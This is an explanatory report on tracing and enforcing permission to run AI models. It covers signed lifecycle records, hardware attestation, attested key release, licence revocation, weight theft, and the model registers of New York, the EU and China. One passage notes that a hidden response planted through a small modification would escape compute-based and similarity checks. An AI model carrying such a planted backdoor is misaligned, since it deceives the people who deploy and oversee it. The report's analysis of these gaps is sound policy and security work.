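The record is evidence of permission. It doesn't stop anyone from running the model unless something checks it first.

### A draft standard for signing each stage of a model's life

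Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to its answers:

1. **Training data.** The provider hashes every document and combines the hashes into one.
2. **Weights.** It signs a hash of the weights.
3. **Compression.** If it compresses the model, it signs the digests of both versions and the size of the errors in each layer.
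4. **Deployment.** It signs a record that links a new public key to one running copy of the model.
5. **Answers.** The running copy signs each answer with the matching private key.

Each record from the second stage onwards refers to an earlier one, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data.

The first stage uses a Merkle tree, which hashes documents in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left. In simplified form, for four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄:

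root = H(H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄))

To prove that the first document was in the training set, the provider reveals h₂ and H(h₃ ∥ h₄), and the auditor recomputes the root. The provider doesn't have to reveal the other documents. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, a proof needs about 24 hashes.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. It is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to the proposal's notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress".

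It also asks customers to trust the provider at every stage. The provider holds the root key, signs the other keys and publishes them on its own website. The sample training record includes the entry "all_licensed: true", whose accuracy depends on the person who typed it. A dishonest provider could sign the digest of one model and run another, as it could with the signed API answers that Guan proposes. The deployment record has a space for a hardware attestation, which could supply evidence from outside the provider, but the draft's nine-step procedure for checking the whole chain has no step for checking the attestation.

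The deployment record contains the model's digest, the time of deployment and the name of the authority that signed the record. It has no field for a licensee, a purpose or an end date, so it can show that someone deployed a model but not that anyone permitted it. If firm A had published a signed record for its weights, the thief could sign a deployment record that refers to it, and the digests would match. An auditor would notice that different parties had signed the two records, but that would also be true of the hospital's lawful deployment.

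### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation provides evidence that comes from the machine instead of the provider. It usually involves a confidential virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer whose memory the processor protects from the owner of the physical server. A typical check has five steps:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a private signing key and certifies the matching public key. NVIDIA fuses this key into its graphics chips during manufacture and never exposes it to software.
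2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the initial software and settings. These hashes are called measurements.
3. A checker sends the machine a fresh random number, so that it can't reuse an old report.
4. The machine returns a signed report that contains the measurements and the random number.
5. The checker follows the signature back to the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

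These measurements often leave out the weights because the machine downloads them after it starts. Someone therefore has to connect the measured software to the weights it loads.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system designed mainly to give users a reliable log of any personal data that an AI service passes on. CORDE also restricts which model can run. Its software image already contains the expected digests of the model's weights, tokenizer and settings. After downloading these files, a loader checks them against the digests, and the program that runs the model can start only if they match.

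The attestation covers the software image, so changing an expected digest also changes the measurements. A user who accepts the measurements therefore accepts one exact set of weights, if the loader works as described. Shiina and colleagues leave users to check the loader by reviewing the code themselves or relying on a trusted auditor, and also assume that the chip makers can be trusted. Each new version of the model needs a new image, and users need a source for its measurements.

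*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which an open-source server hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the digest to the attestation report. The checker trusts the digest because it has verified the server's code. The same server can then run many models, but the checker has to compare the reported digest with the one in the licence.

Both arrangements could still fail if the file changed after it was checked but before it was used. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) prevents this by checking the weights in protected memory and passing those same bytes to the program that runs the model.

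Li and colleagues also show why the permission may need to cover settings. Their system combines a public base model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. For an input h, a layer computes:

f(h) = W₀h + λB(Ah)

W₀ is the base model's weights, A and B are the adapter's, and λ controls how strongly the adapter applies. If λ is 0, the adapter has no effect and the output comes from the base model alone, even though every weights file has the right digest. In tests, setting λ to 2 changed the answers, and setting it to 0 gave the same answers as switching the adapter off. The loader therefore checks λ as well as the files.

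### Sending the key only to an approved machine

Attestation can also help to enforce a licence. Suppose B gives the hospital an encrypted copy of the model and keeps the decryption key in a key service:

1. B decides which machines and software may receive the key, and gives the service an approved list.
2. The hospital starts its machine, which asks the service for the key.
3. The service sends a random number, and the machine returns its attestation report.
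4. The service compares the report with the list.
5. If everything matches, it sends the key over a connection that only the attested machine can read.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

This is called attested key release. Companies already use the underlying hardware to protect proprietary weights in other companies' data centres. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives the example of Dell and SpaceXAI.

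NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this check as the step that lets a company enforce its contract. The company can enforce only the terms that somebody has encoded in the approved list or the approved software this way, and a term such as "no resale" is hard to express as a measurement.

Li and colleagues' rule for releasing a secret makes the division of labour clear. The adapter's owner sends the key only if four conditions all hold:

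CryptoValid(Q) ∧ PlatformAllowed(Q, π) ∧ ApplicationAllowed(Q, L, w, π) ∧ BindingMatches(Q, c)

Q is the attestation report, L is the log of how the machine started, w is the name of the approved workload, and c is the details of the current connection, including the random number. π is the adapter owner's policy. Intel's certificates help establish that Q is genuine and that the hardware is up to date, but not that the owner wants this machine to have the adapter, which depends on π.

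During the experiment, an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's start-up menu. Intel's records still listed the hardware as up to date, but the new log didn't match the approved one, so the verifier did not release the key.

An approved list can also be too loose. The sample policy in Microsoft's guide to key release on Azure requires the machine to use AMD's confidential-computing hardware and comply with Azure's rules for such machines. A separate access rule specifies which virtual machine may request the key. Neither the policy nor the access rule specifies the software or the model. If B copied the sample unchanged, the hospital could load altered software on the permitted machine and still receive the key, as long as the machine passed Azure's checks.

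Whoever keeps the list can change it. If A set up the key service before selling the model, A could keep approving machines after 1 March and refuse B's customers. B therefore needs control of the service as part of the sale. B should also encrypt the model with a new key, because A may have kept the old one. This changes the encrypted file, but the decrypted weights still have the digest 9f2c…41.

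The party that keeps the list may not be the legal owner, even if the system's designers call it the owner. In Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, the "model owner" is usually the organisation that trained the model, but sometimes the one that adapted it. The hospital could be the "model owner" of its fine-tuned version and control the key, even though its contract with B gave B the rights.

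### When the licence ends on 30 June

On 1 July, after the hospital's permission has ended, its software still has the same measurements and its chip still has the same valid certificate. Attestation would still succeed, so B needs another way to withdraw permission.

B has three main options, which also perform differently if it cancels early, say at noon on 10 June because the hospital hasn't paid:

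| Method | When the licence ends on 30 June | If B cancels at noon on 10 June | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential that expires on 30 June | The model stops at midnight | The model runs for another 20½ days | Somebody turns back the clock |
| Revocation list, checked daily | The model stops within a day of B's listing the licence | The model stops within a day of B's listing the licence | The software can't reach the list and carries on |
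| Refused key | The model stops at the next restart | The model stops at the next restart | The server never restarts, or an outage blocks a licensed user |

An expiring credential is the simplest choice for a licence with a fixed end date, because B doesn't have to send anything on that date. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) builds on the idea of a chip that checks a signed licence without a network connection. The licence specifies an expiry date and a computation budget. Such chips are still prototypes.

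The machine also needs a reliable clock and a way to prevent anyone from restoring its saved state from June. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes one system that adds both, along with secure transfers between machines, in about 750 lines of code. B could make an early cancellation take effect sooner by issuing one-day credentials and renewing them every morning. But then a fault in B's renewal service would prevent a hospital that had paid from running the model.

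A revocation list lets B withdraw permission at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the hospital's software next checks the list. Chip makers face the same delay when they revoke certificates. A sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists a certificate as good and the next update as 24 hours later. Someone who stored that reply could keep accepting the certificate for almost a day after NVIDIA revoked it. If the hospital's software keeps running when it can't reach the list, the hospital can evade a cancellation by disconnecting it from the network. If the software stops instead, a network fault can keep the hospital from using a model it still has permission to run.

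The effect of a revocation also depends on what is revoked. In Sharif's draft, a provider can revoke a running model's signing key by removing it from the published list, and customers must then reject answers signed with that key. The model keeps running, so someone who doesn't check signatures wouldn't notice the revocation.

Refusing the key is an effective way to stop a model from running after a restart. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider disables the key and decryption is expected to fail when the machine starts. But attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, as NVIDIA explains. A machine that is already running therefore keeps the decrypted weights in memory. If the hospital restarts its server every night at 2 a.m., a cancellation at noon takes effect 14 hours later. If it restarts the server only for repairs,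 the cancellation could take months to take effect.

B should also block release of the key at the key service rather than wait for an old attestation to expire. Azure's attestation tokens last eight hours, so one issued at 11 p.m. on 30 June is still valid at 6 a.m. the next day. Azure's release policy also can't set a cutoff such as "before 1 July", because its conditions can only test whether two values are equal. Microsoft lets customers give a key an expiry date, but before relying on that date, B should test whether the service blocks the release of an expired key.

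The best arrangement for this licence is for B to approve only software that stops the model and erases the key at midnight on 30 June, and then to refuse the key to any machine that restarts afterwards. If the hospital removed the date check, the measurements would change and it would lose access to the key. Since a hospital may depend on the model at midnight, the contract should probably include a few days' grace, and the software should use the same end date.

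### Copies that are already unencrypted

None of these methods affects the thief, who copied an unencrypted file on 15 May. The thief doesn't need B's key and has no reason to check an expiry date or a revocation list. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that for models on customers' devices, revocation can cut off future updates and keys but "cannot recall weights already extracted".

With attested key release in place before the theft, the thief would have copied only an encrypted file. Even then, B would be relying on hardware in a building that the hospital controls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can learn about protected computations from their timing and memory use. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) excludes attacks by people with physical access to the machine, which is a serious omission for a licence like the hospital's.

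Some researchers instead try to make a leaked copy less useful. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses some of a model's most important weights as a key, which is needed to restore the model's full accuracy. This could stop a thief who has only the rest of the weights, but not a former licensee who kept the key. The paper leaves revocation for later work. Locked models may also leak their keys. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* describes an attack that recovered information about one earlier scheme's key from the locked weights and the model's answers.

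The developer of an open-weight model deliberately gives everyone an unencrypted copy. Moonshot has no technical way to switch off the copies of Kimi K2.5 that other companies have downloaded. It can set stricter terms for later models, as it did with Kimi K3. It can also sue a company that breaks the terms of an existing licence, though the case may depend on whether copyright covers weights. Some licences leave the developer no general right to withdraw permission. For example, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms make the copyright permission irrevocable.

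Contracts can also support the technical controls. An evaluation licence from NVIDIA forbids users from bypassing encryption or other technical limits. If B's contract had a similar term and the hospital broke the encryption after 30 June, B could sue for that as well as for the unlicensed use.

### Three kinds of permission

B's licence settles whether the rights holder objects to the hospital's use of the model. The hospital may also require approval from its own safety committee, and the law may require approval from a regulator. The hospital can have any one of these without the others:

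| Situation | B's licence | Hospital's own approval | Regulator's approval, where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keep using an approved model after 30 June | No | Yes | Yes |
| A department starts before the safety committee has met | Yes | No | Yes |
| The committee approves a use that the regulator hasn't cleared | Yes | Yes | No |

Chandra and colleagues propose that approval could also come from the people an AI agent affects. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and each side's support is:

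S = (Σ √c)²

Here c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has 36. The supporters win, even though they gave only 20 units in total, because the formula gives more weight to the number of people than to the amount. If the margin is large enough, the agent receives a budget of computation, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require such a vote, or that a laboratory could use a simpler version as an internal check. Neither the voters nor the regulator would need any rights in the model, and their approval wouldn't replace a licence from B.

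Regulators could use attestation too. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision, and requires the authority to give written proof of what a company did there. *KNOX* is a design for producing evidence to support that proof. It runs an AI agent in protected hardware, blocks actions that break a stated policy, and signs a record of the agent's actions and a hash of the model's weights. Several regulators can check the record without seeing the weights. The record would help show which model the regulator had assessed, but a thief could put a stolen copy through the same tests and get an equally good result.

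The three approvers can also obstruct one another. The hospital's security team may approve an urgent software update and install it on a Friday night. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the operator to record new reference values after such a change before the machine can receive a production key. If nobody at B approves the new measurements until Monday, the hospital can't restart the model that weekend, even though its licence runs until 30 June and its committee and regulator have approved the model.

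## Public registers in New York, the European Union and China

A regulator that objects to how a model is running needs to know which company to contact. New York, the European Union and China have each created a register that helps with this. In New York, companies that train the largest models file statements about themselves. The EU's database will list AI systems for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. China requires filings for services that could influence public opinion, which covers most public chatbots. None of the published requirements includes a hash of the weights, as the AI-ID proposal does, or a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).

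### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained one and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the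 regulator's costs.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the required contents of the statement:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main place of business and its New York offices
- its major owners
- the names and details of three contacts

Most of this establishes legal identity. The owners listed are those of the company, not the model. A private company has to name everyone who holds 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to name holders of 50% or more, and many have no such holder. If firm B were private, its statement would show who its investors were, but not that B had bought its model from firm A.

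The statute doesn't list a model's name, version or digest among the information a developer must provide, so a developer with five frontier models has to provide the same information as a developer with one.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, after any material change to the information in it, and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But the statement doesn't have to mention the model, so if a developer sold its only frontier model, the old and new statements might differ only in their dates.

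The buyer's duties are less clear. The Act requires only large frontier developers to file, and it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. If B had only ever bought finished weights, it would not seem to meet this definition. The penalty clause refers more broadly to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a filing that the section requires. A court might apply those words to B, but they more naturally refer to the companies that already had to file. The law may therefore let a frontier model leave the register when its developer sells it.

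After notice and a hearing, a company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets these larger penalties as also covering a missing disclosure statement.

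Filing a statement is a condition of operating in New York, but it isn't an approval. Section 1428 sets no safety test for the model and gives the regulator no procedure for granting or refusing permission. The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A company can appear on that list without anyone having examined its models or its right to use them.

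The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers have until 1 January to register.

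DIGIT could fill the gap about models without a new statute by asking each developer to list its frontier models with their digests and owners. Section 1428 lets it decide the statement's form and required information, and another section lets it adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. No such rule appears to exist yet.

New York requires information about individual models, but developers publish it on their own websites. Before deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Those restrictions are closer to a deployment authorisation than anything in the register, but they apply to all users and don't show whether a particular hospital has a licence.

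The Act also leaves large developers to explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. In effect, each developer sets its own rule for what counts as the same model. This fits Glukhov's view that model identity is a convention, but a developer that wants to write fewer reports has a reason to choose a rule that counts more modified versions as the same model.

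### The EU's register of systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, which include tools for hiring, marking exams and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then releases it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

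CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. An entry in the EU database therefore describes a product, which could contain several models.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must submit and keep up to date. The fields can be sorted as follows:

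| Question | Fields in the entry |
|---|---|
| Which system is it? | Trade name, any other "unambiguous reference", intended purpose, and a short description of its data and logic |
| Who is legally responsible? | Name, address and contact details of the provider, of anyone filing for it and of any authorised representative |
| Who owns the model? | None |
| Does it have permission? | Market status, any outside certificate and its expiry date, a declaration of conformity, and the countries where the system is available |

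An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties there. This gives regulators someone to contact if the provider is in California or Shenzhen. The entry identifies companies by name and address, not by a unique company number.

The fields about permission cover compliance with the AI Act, and none records a rights holder's consent. They also rely heavily on the provider's own statements, because the law lets providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration themselves. In those cases, there is no outside certificate to enter in the register.

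Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register. A public hospital would enter its own name, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its impact assessments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 131* adds that other users may register voluntarily. The hospital's entry would connect a named operator to a named system, which New York's register doesn't do. But it has no field for the hospital's licence or the licence's end date.

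The public won't be able to see every system, because the recital puts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section of the database and systems for critical infrastructure only in national registers.

### Could a digest be the "unambiguous reference"?

Annex VIII requires the trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference allowing the identification and traceability" of the system, but it doesn't specify a format for the reference. A product number or a digest would probably qualify.

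A digest of the weights alone would be too narrow because it would not cover the system's settings. Suppose a triage system gives each patient a score and marks anyone above 70 as urgent. If the provider raises the cut-off to 80, the system will treat some patients differently, but the weights and their digest will stay the same. The provider could instead list every file and setting in a manifest, like the one used in model signing, and enter the manifest's digest in the register.

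If a register recorded only the digest of each release's manifest, two companies' products built on the same model would have unrelated digests because their other files differ. The most useful entry would have one digest for the complete release and another for each model inside it. If researchers found a dangerous fault in one model, a regulator could search for its digest and find every registered product that contained an unaltered copy.

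Updates would be the main practical burden. A provider that released a new version every week would have to change its entry 52 times a year. Some customers would still be running older versions, so the entry should list every digest with its date. The list would also show which version followed which, providing the traceability that Annex VIII requires.

A hospital could check the model against the list only if it had its own copy, not just access through an API. Annex VIII doesn't require a digest, so one provider could enter a digest and another could enter "version 4", and a regulator would have no way to tell that the two products used the same model.

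### When a customer becomes the provider

The company legally responsible for a system can change while the model stays the same. Article 25 of the AI Act sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* summarises them:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
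2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The first requires no technical change. If a distributor replaces A's logo with its own, the product has a new provider, but the weights still have the digest 9f2c…41. *Article 25*, as published by activeMind.legal, allows the two companies to divide the duties differently by contract, so a regulator may need to read that contract as well as the name on the product.

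Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a triage system on its own patient records, and this affects the system's accuracy. The hospital may have become the provider, unless the original provider had assessed this kind of fine-tuning in advance, in which case the modification is not substantial. The resulting weights could be identical in both cases. A fingerprint would show how much the weights had changed, but whether the modification is substantial also depends on what the assessment file covers.

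The third can happen without changing the weights. B licensed its model to the hospital for drafting clinical notes. If the hospital started using it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the new purpose would be high-risk and the hospital would become the provider. It would then have a provider's duties under EU law and would also be breaking its licence from B.

In all three cases, the original company stops being the provider of that system, though it normally has to cooperate with the new provider. Deciding which changes are substantial is still difficult. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities.

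### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. The Annex VIII database has no separate entries for these models because it registers systems.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold for when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version:

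C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

C is the amount of computation used in training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it instead takes a third of a fixed figure given in the guidelines: 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and 10²³ for others.

The hospital would be nowhere near the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. If B's model had 400 billion weights and the hospital fine-tuned all of them on 100 million tokens of patient records, this would take:

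6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

If the original training had taken 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵, or roughly 140,000 times as much.

By contrast, Robinson estimates that Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's had, which is nine times the threshold. If the estimate is right and Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor is its provider under the guidelines wherever it offers the model in the EU. Any duty under Moonshot's licence is separate.

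A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. It is less clear who updates the documentation after a smaller change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for such a modification. If nobody updates the documentation, it will no longer match the model in use.

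Compute is also a weak measure of how much a change matters. The rule would probably miss a hidden response planted through a small change, as would the AI-ID plan's similarity score. It is easier to apply than a judgement about behaviour, since companies usually know how much compute they have used, but it mainly identifies the modifications that used the most compute.

An organization can be a provider under the rules for systems without being one under the rules for models. The hospital's fine-tuning is much too small to make it the provider of a general-purpose model, but the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the fine-tuned model for emergency triage.

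### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators hurried it through so that new deadlines for high-risk systems would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. They signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

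The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Commission had proposed tying the start to when technical standards and guidance became available, but CERRE notes that legislators chose fixed dates. Companies therefore know when the registration duty starts, even if the guidelines on substantial modification are late.

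The Omnibus also shortened the register entry for systems that providers conclude aren't high-risk under Article 6(3). These systems are for uses listed in Annex III but perform only a minor task, such as sorting documents before a person reads them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that providers still have to register them, but with less information.

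The version of *Annex VIII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that legislators deleted two fields from these entries: a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and a list of the countries where the system was available. The provider must still enter its own details, the system's trade name, other reference, purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that the provider relies on.

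This has little effect on whether outsiders can identify the system or the company, but it makes the provider's conclusion harder for them to challenge. They will see which exception the provider has claimed but not its reasons. Providers must still write down their assessment before release, and national authorities can ask for it. A patients' group that suspected that a hospital's AI system did more than sort documents would have to persuade an authority to look into it.

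### China's filings

China has two overlapping systems, both run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its local offices. The older one covers algorithms. Provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require a company to file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public within ten working days of launch. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended this duty to services that generate text, images or sound, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them.

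The second system covers generative AI services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, companies apply separately to the CAC through its local office, submitting a security self-assessment, a set of test questions and a list of blocked keywords. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not normally cover a hospital that used a model only for internal work.

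A company whose app calls an already filed model through its API can use a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed generative AI services and 105 apps or functions registered this way.

A company must display its algorithm filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public information. In April 2024 the CAC also told companies with generative AI products to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page.

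One such number is Beijing-YunQue-20230821, for a model from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It consists of a place, the model's name in Latin letters and a date. It resembles the readable code in the AI-ID plan but lacks the four characters derived from the hash, so no part of it depends on the model's weights.

The fields can again be sorted by what they help to establish:

| Question | What the Chinese filings provide |
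|---|---|
| Which model or service is it? | The name of the model or algorithm, its purpose, the product and a filing number |
| Who is legally responsible? | The company's name, with identity documents supplied to the regulator |
| Who owns the model? | No public field |
| Does it have permission? | The regulator's acceptance of the filing |

China's algorithm filing system has a stronger check on legal identity than the EU database. A company must supply documents such as its business licence, which carries its unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier given to each registered organisation. Like a legal entity identifier (LEI), the code distinguishes companies with similar names. The company must also name a person responsible for the algorithm's security.

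Like a plain LEI, though, the filing number is easy to copy, so a fake chatbot could display a real company's number. To catch this, a user has to look up the number and check that both the company and the product match. The regulator can cancel a false filing and, in serious cases, impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

In China, having a generative AI filing accepted is closer to receiving permission than filing in New York is. Regulators assess the application and can test the model's answers before accepting the filing, and companies generally wait for acceptance before opening a service to the public. But the permission comes only from the state, so a company could complete the process for a model it had no licence to use, unless the regulator also asked for evidence of its rights.

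The published rules don't tie the filing to particular weights. The tests concern how the service behaved when the regulator examined it. A company could later replace the weights and keep displaying the same name and number. The algorithm provisions require companies to update their filings within ten working days of a change, but they don't specify whether new weights count as a change. A strict official might count them as one if they make the self-assessment report inaccurate.

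Checks on models built on other models also rely on names. Under a February 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, companies that based a service on someone else's foundation model were to use one that had been filed. An official could look up the base model's name in the public list, but would need a digest, a fingerprint or access to the company's servers to confirm that the service used that model.

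### One sale and one fine-tuning in three registers

Suppose it is 2028 and firm A has trained a frontier model, with the digest 9f2c…41, and has filed a disclosure statement in New York. It sells an emergency triage system in the EU and runs a public chatbot in China, both built on that model. On 1 March, A sells the model and both products to firm B, which puts its own name on them. On 20 April, B fine-tunes the model and uses the new version in both products.

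| | Sale on 1 March | Fine-tuning on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| **Digest** | Stays the same | Changes |
| **New York** | A renews its statement; B files if it is a large frontier developer | No update to the disclosure statement |
| **European Union** | B registers as the new provider | Update if the change is substantial or makes any entry out of date |
| **China** | The filings need the new company's details | Unclear, because the rules don't mention weights |

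Only New York requires a renewed statement when ownership alone changes. If B had bought the model but let A continue to offer both products under A's name, the provider in the EU and the filer in China could have stayed the same. Both registers would have been correct about who offered the products, but a reader who assumed A owned the model would have been wrong. New York would still have required A to renew its statement, though the statement need not name the model or the buyer.

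The fine-tuning creates a different set of weights but doesn't change B's name, address or investors, so B has nothing to update in New York's register. If B is a frontier developer and the modification is substantial by its own criteria, it must publish a new transparency report on its website.

In the EU, the result depends on A's original conformity assessment and on what the fine-tuning did. If A had planned for regular training on new patient records, and B stayed within that plan, B might not have to change the entry. If the new version became less accurate for children in a way A had not foreseen in the assessment, B would probably have made a substantial modification, and would have to assess the system again and update the database. If the entry had contained a digest, B would have had to update the entry in either case.

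In China, the chatbot's public entry could show the same name, company, purpose and filing number before and after 20 April, so a user who compared the two versions would find no sign of the new weights. If the fine-tuning made B's security assessment inaccurate, B would have good reason to report the change, but somebody would first have to decide that the assessment was no longer accurate.

The three records would also be hard to connect. The triage system has a trade name in the EU, the chatbot has another name in China, and New York's list need not contain any product names. An investigator who suspected that a fault in the chatbot also affected the triage system would have to ask B. If the EU and Chinese entries both contained model digests, the investigator could match them in seconds. The digests would differ if B fine-tuned the model separately for each product, in which case B would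 also need to record that both versions descended from 9f2c…41.

If a thief copies the weights in May, none of the three entries has to change, because B still owns the model and offers the same products. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The thief could set up a company, build a triage system on the stolen model and register the company as the system's provider in the EU. Annex VIII would require the company's name, address and declaration of conformity, but no evidence that it had any right to the model.
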